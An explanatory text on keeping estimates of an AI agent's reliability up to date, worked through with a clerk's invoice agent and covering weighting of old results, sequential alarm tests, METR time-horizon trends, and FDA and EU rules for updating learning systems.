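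Developers can build their own harnesses, which makes scores harder to compare. Strands Agents, which offers an open-source toolkit for building agents, reported a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The higher score is a developer's claim about its own product. Developers can also practise on the public games, and a good result there may not carry over. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one prize-winning entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the competition's leaderboard.

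The clerk should therefore ask what the agent could remember during her vendor's test. If the vendor tested the agent with its full history but sells a version that keeps only the last ten invoices, the published score comes from a different version than hers.

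## Keeping an estimate of competence up to date

A vendor's test shows what an agent could do on the day of the test. The clerk's own log is more recent, but if the agent has been learning, the log includes results from when the agent was better or worse than it is now. To estimate what the agent can do today, she has to decide how much weight to give each old result.

Suppose the clerk's log covers 300 invoices in six blocks of 50. Her agent got 50% right in the first block, then 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. A colleague's agent had the same scores in reverse order. Each agent got 225 invoices right, an average of 75%, but the clerk's agent now makes no mistakes and her colleague's is wrong half the time.

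### Giving recent results more weight

With a moving window, the clerk averages only the latest results, such as the last 50, and ignores the rest. With discounting, she keeps every result but multiplies its weight by a factor f, between 0 and 1, each time a new one arrives:

estimate = Σ (f^age × result) / Σ f^age

Each result is scored 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong. A window averages only the most recent results. Discounting averages all of them, but weights each by f raised to the power of its age, which is the number of results since. If f is 1, this is the plain average, and if f is 0, only the latest result counts. *Dynamic Ensemble Size Adjustment for Memory Constrained Mondrian Forest* (2022) compares the two methods for a program that learns from a stream of data. A window uses more memory because the program has to store every result in it, whereas discounting needs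 only running totals. As a log grows, the total weight of its results approaches 1/(1 − f), which *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats as the length of the method's memory. For the 2022 paper's f of 0.995, that is 200 results. In a long log, discounting is the same as the error-correction rule for trust, which moves trust a fraction k of the way toward each new result, with f equal to 1 − k.

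The clerk could also discount whole blocks, halving the weight of each earlier one. For her improving agent, this gives

(100 + 90/2 + 80/4 + 70/8 + 60/16 + 50/32) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32) = 91%

For her colleague's agent, it gives 59%. But these estimates use less of the information in the record. To measure the loss, statisticians divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here the result is 2.9 blocks, so the discounted log is about as informative as 145 trials instead of 300. The last column of the table shows the resulting 95% margin of error for an agent that had stayed at 75% throughout.

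| Method | Improving agent | Worsening agent | Information, in trials | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75% | 75% | 300 | ±5 points |
| Half weight for each earlier block | 91% | 59% | 145 | ±7 points |
| Last two blocks only | 95% | 55% | 100 | ±8 points |
| Last block only | 100% | 50% | 50 | ±12 points |

### Delay against noise

Shortening the memory of an estimate helps it keep up with a changing agent but makes it fluctuate more by chance. Suppose an agent is right about 75% of the time and improving by one percentage point every six invoices. If the clerk uses error correction with k at 0.01, her estimate will eventually lag the agent's accuracy by about 16.5 points, with a typical random error of 3 points. If k is 0.1, the lag falls to 1.5 points but the typical random error rises to 10.

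The best compromise depends on how fast the agent changes. If its competence drifts up or down at random by a typical amount s per invoice, and single results have a variance of v, the best k satisfies

k² / (1 − k) = s² / v

For an agent that is right about 75% of the time, v is 0.1875. If its competence typically moves by one percentage point per invoice, the best k is about 0.023, a memory of 44 invoices. If it moves by a tenth of a point, the best memory is about 430 invoices. So a clerk should rely on the last few dozen results if her agent learns from her every day, but can use nearly everything since the latest update if it changes only with the vendor's updates.

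However, she usually won't know s. *Online Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Operator Performance* (2016) notes that nobody can tune these settings properly before learning starts, because the variability of the errors also changes with conditions. A practical answer is to keep two estimates, one with a short memory and one with a long memory, and investigate any large gap between them. Strickland and colleagues found that many people's own estimates behaved much like this.

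### Estimating a trend

Both methods treat old results as out-of-date measurements of the present. A trend model instead uses them to estimate the direction of change. A straight line fitted to the improving agent's six blocks correctly puts its current level at 100%. This estimate draws on the equivalent of about 95 trials' information, nearly twice what the last block provides alone.

But the same line predicts 110% for the next block, which is impossible. An S-shaped logistic curve, which can't go above 100%, estimates the agent's competence at 95% now and 97% in the next block. For the worsening agent, the line predicts 40% in the next block and the logistic curve predicts 31%. Both models fit the same 300 results reasonably well, but their predictions differ by nine points only one block ahead.

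Neither curve shows why the agent was improving. If it was learning the coding rules of 20 suppliers, its competence will level off once it knows them, and a curve fitted to the steep part of its progress won't predict that. The clerk can use a trend to decide when to test the agent again or whether to keep teaching it, but she needs an estimate of its current competence to decide whether to accept today's invoice unchecked.

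### Scoring an answer before the agent learns from it

If the clerk corrects an invoice and then tests the agent on the same invoice, a right answer may show only that the agent stored the correction. She can avoid this by recording whether each proposal was right before the agent sees the answer and learns from it. Researchers call this prequential or test-then-train evaluation, and *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) describes it as the most common strategy in practice for programs that learn from a stream of data.

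Prequential scores tend to be lower than scores from a separate test because they include the agent's poor early results. The paper suggests reducing this effect by using a window of recent results or discounting older ones. The clerk also has to learn the right answer fairly soon. If she learns of errors only from the month-end accounts, even a well-weighted estimate describes the agent as it was last month.

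Her log will also be misleading if she checks only the invoices that look doubtful. Suppose she checks 20 doubtful invoices out of 100 and accepts the other 80 without checking. If the agent is right on 10 of the 20 and 76 of the 80, its accuracy is 50% in her log but 86% overall. She could correct for this by also checking eight of the other 80 at random, which would take 40 minutes, and counting each of those results ten times.

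A change in an agent's mix of work can look like learning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 23% of research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work in March and 46% in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. In one breakdown, agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of an agent's work and such coding made up the rest, its overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any gain in skill. A fairer comparison would calculate the rate for each kind of task and combine the rates in the same proportions every month.

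### Repeated checks and sudden changes

The clerk could run a statistical test every week to see whether her agent has fallen below 90%. An ordinary test at the 5% level, run once, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If she repeats it on the growing log and the agent never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 19% after ten tests and 25% after twenty.

Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. According to *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), their guarantee holds only for a sample size that the analyst fixes before seeing any data. An analyst who keeps looking and stops when the result seems interesting loses this guarantee. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that remains valid however often she looks and whenever she stops. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic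 confidence sequences* how to build such intervals whose widths still shrink toward zero as results accumulate.

A simple test of this kind needs only a pocket calculator. The clerk starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 3 after each invoice the agent gets wrong and by 7/9 after each one it gets right, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. The multipliers compare an agent that is right 70% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time, since the first is three times as likely to be wrong and 7/9 as likely to be right. If the agent's chance of being right never falls below 90%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if she checks it after every invoice for years. If the agent is only 70% reliable from the start, the average wait for the alarm is between 20 and 27 invoices.

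The test is much slower if the agent starts well and then gets worse. After 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the score is below 0.00001, and if the agent's accuracy then drops to 70%, the alarm takes about 95 more invoices to go off. The clerk can fix this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. She then loses the lifetime guarantee, because any agent that sometimes errs will eventually set off a false alarm. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but real changes slower to detect.

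*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) makes the same trade-off between limiting false alarms and raising real ones quickly. It tracks a model's average expected error since monitoring began, which a long good start can also keep low after the model gets worse. If an invoice agent gets 90% of its first 200 invoices right and then 60% of the next 50, its average accuracy is still 84%.

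*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a sensible warning system should ignore benign shifts and respond only when performance falls substantially. For example, a supplier may switch to blue paper without affecting the agent's accuracy. The clerk's score ignores such changes because it depends on whether the agent's answers are right, whatever the invoices look like. But it can reveal a problem only after the agent has made errors. When the clerk hears that a supplier is about to change its layout, she can test the agent without waiting for errors.

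### What should prompt a new test

| Change | Why old results may mislead | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| An update from the vendor | The new version may fail where the old one succeeded | Old invoices on which the two versions disagree |
| New tools or memory | The agent may do better, or do things it couldn't do before | Work that uses the new tool or memory, and whether the agent keeps to its permissions |
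| A new kind of task | Earlier success may not carry over | A few cases with known answers |
| A shift in the environment | What the agent learned may no longer apply | Invoices that have arrived since the shift |
| Higher stakes | The agent is the same, but the clerk can tolerate fewer errors | Many more cases, especially costly ones |

After an update, the clerk can give the old record less weight instead of keeping or discarding all of it. For the agent that handled 200 domestic invoices correctly before an update and then got 8 of the next 40 wrong, keeping the full record gave an estimate of 96%, and discarding it gave 79%. If she shrinks the old counts to a tenth of their size at the update, the Beta model gives 87%, which is low enough for her to resume checking. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much the vendor changed, which the vendor is better placed to know than she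 is.

When the stakes rise, an agent needs a new test even if it hasn't changed. The clerk can now accept a proposal unchecked if its chance of being wrong is below one in ten. If the firm starts using the agent for payments on which an error wastes 500 minutes instead of 50, that limit drops to one in a hundred. An unbroken run of 29 right answers shows, with 95% confidence, that an agent is more than 90% reliable, but she would need a run of 299 to show that it is more than 99% reliable.

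A clerk should also test the agent on a schedule, because some changes come without notice. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse although nobody had changed the model, so a clerk who waited for an announcement would have had no reason to test.

### How quickly appraisals of AI models age

METR's time horizons show how soon a measurement of the best available AI can go out of date. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR pays experts to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

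METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that the time horizon of frontier models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the fastest rate, the horizon roughly quadruples in six months. Testing a model typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, during which the frontier horizon would grow by 6% to 12%. These rates compare successive models, though, and a model that nobody modifies doesn't improve this way. The clerk's appraisal therefore goes out of date this fast only if her vendor keeps replacing the model behind her agent with the latest one.

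Some of the changes in METR's figures come from changes in how it measures. For the January release, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and switched to different testing software. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set.

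On 20 November 2026, METR published a newer appraisal, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, compared with about four months on the earlier chart, and adds that models still fall short of people on work requiring judgement. The new set includes longer tasks, so the warning about 16 hours need not apply to it in the same way.

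The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger experts on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

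A doubling in time horizon also isn't a fixed amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A fast doubling time between 2 and 30 minutes would be a poor basis for predicting progress on longer tasks.

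Forecasts from these curves have missed in both directions. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict how long a task models could complete without writing out their reasoning. Its median prediction was that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it projected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, now puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the *Think Fast* test, but it suggests that progress they expected to take years took months.

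Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's figures support him about current ability. In October, its agents succeeded on just under half of research tasks requiring two to four hours, whereas Faisal reports a horizon of about a week on METR's tests. But the two figures measure different kinds of work, because OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, while METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR warns that agents do worse on messier tasks. The clerk's work is closer in messiness to OpenAI's than to METR's, so she has a reason to trust her own log over any published horizon.

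AI development may also be speeding up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a 5 November report in which METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

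### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

When a regulator approves a medical device containing AI, it approves a particular version. Requiring manufacturers to apply again for every retraining would slow useful updates, but never requiring it would soon make approval mean little. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

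The procedure has four steps, which a program that marks suspected tumours on lung scans can illustrate.

1. The manufacturer writes the plan. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes its three parts in an earlier version of the guidance: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Here the planned change might be retraining on images from a second make of scanner, and the method might require the new version to find at least 92% of tumours in a set of scans kept back for testing.
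2. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
3. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers, as long as it follows the agreed method. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that it doesn't need a new application for each one.
4. If the manufacturer wants to make a change outside the plan, it has to consider whether that change requires a new application. Using the program on a different group of patients might well require one.

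The guidance itself is advisory. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

The FDA judges the manufacturer's method in advance but doesn't examine the results of each covered update before doctors use it, so much depends on how demanding the agreed tests are. If the only requirement is to find 92% of tumours, a new version could pass while missing a kind of tumour that the old one always found, and radiologists who had learned to rely on the program to find that kind would be worse off. The plan also covers only changes the manufacturer makes to the device. If a hospital buys new scanners or starts to see different patients, the program may become less competent without being modified, and the plan wouldn't apply.

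### The European rule for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to systems it classes as high-risk, which include programs that rank job applicants, as well as many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements for accuracy, documentation, human oversight and other matters. Under *Article 43*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the current customer continues to use the system.

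The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. A change to such a system or its performance isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule's purpose, adds that the assessment must have covered these changes. Under the recital, a fresh assessment may be needed after changes such as a new operating system or software architecture, or after any change in the system's intended purpose.

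The provider of a program that ranks job applicants would therefore decide before the assessment how the program may learn. It might plan to retrain the program monthly on recruiters' decisions, and state which parts can change and how far accuracy may vary. The documentation and the assessment would both cover this plan. The provider could then retrain the program monthly within those limits without a new assessment, but using the program to choose which employees to dismiss would require one because that is a different purpose.

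None of this binds providers yet. An amending law has postponed the high-risk duties, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

It is hard to determine a change in advance when the purpose of learning is to pick up what nobody knew beforehand. A provider can fix the method and the limits on performance, but not which applicants the program will rank differently in six months. The exception doesn't specify how narrow those limits must be. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so an outside body may never examine the plan or the first version. The Act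 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, which should catch some failures, but the provider does this checking too.

The EU's separate law on medical devices also applies to devices that keep learning, which adds to the uncertainty. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* concludes that the two laws together don't make clear what assessment such a device needs when it adapts.

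The clerk's agent falls outside both procedures, since sorting invoices is neither a medical use nor, in itself, on the EU's high-risk list. Her firm could still use the same method in its contract with the vendor. The contract would list the changes the vendor may make without asking and the tests each new version must pass first. Those tests should include the firm's own invoices, with a limit on how many the new version may get wrong that the old one got right.
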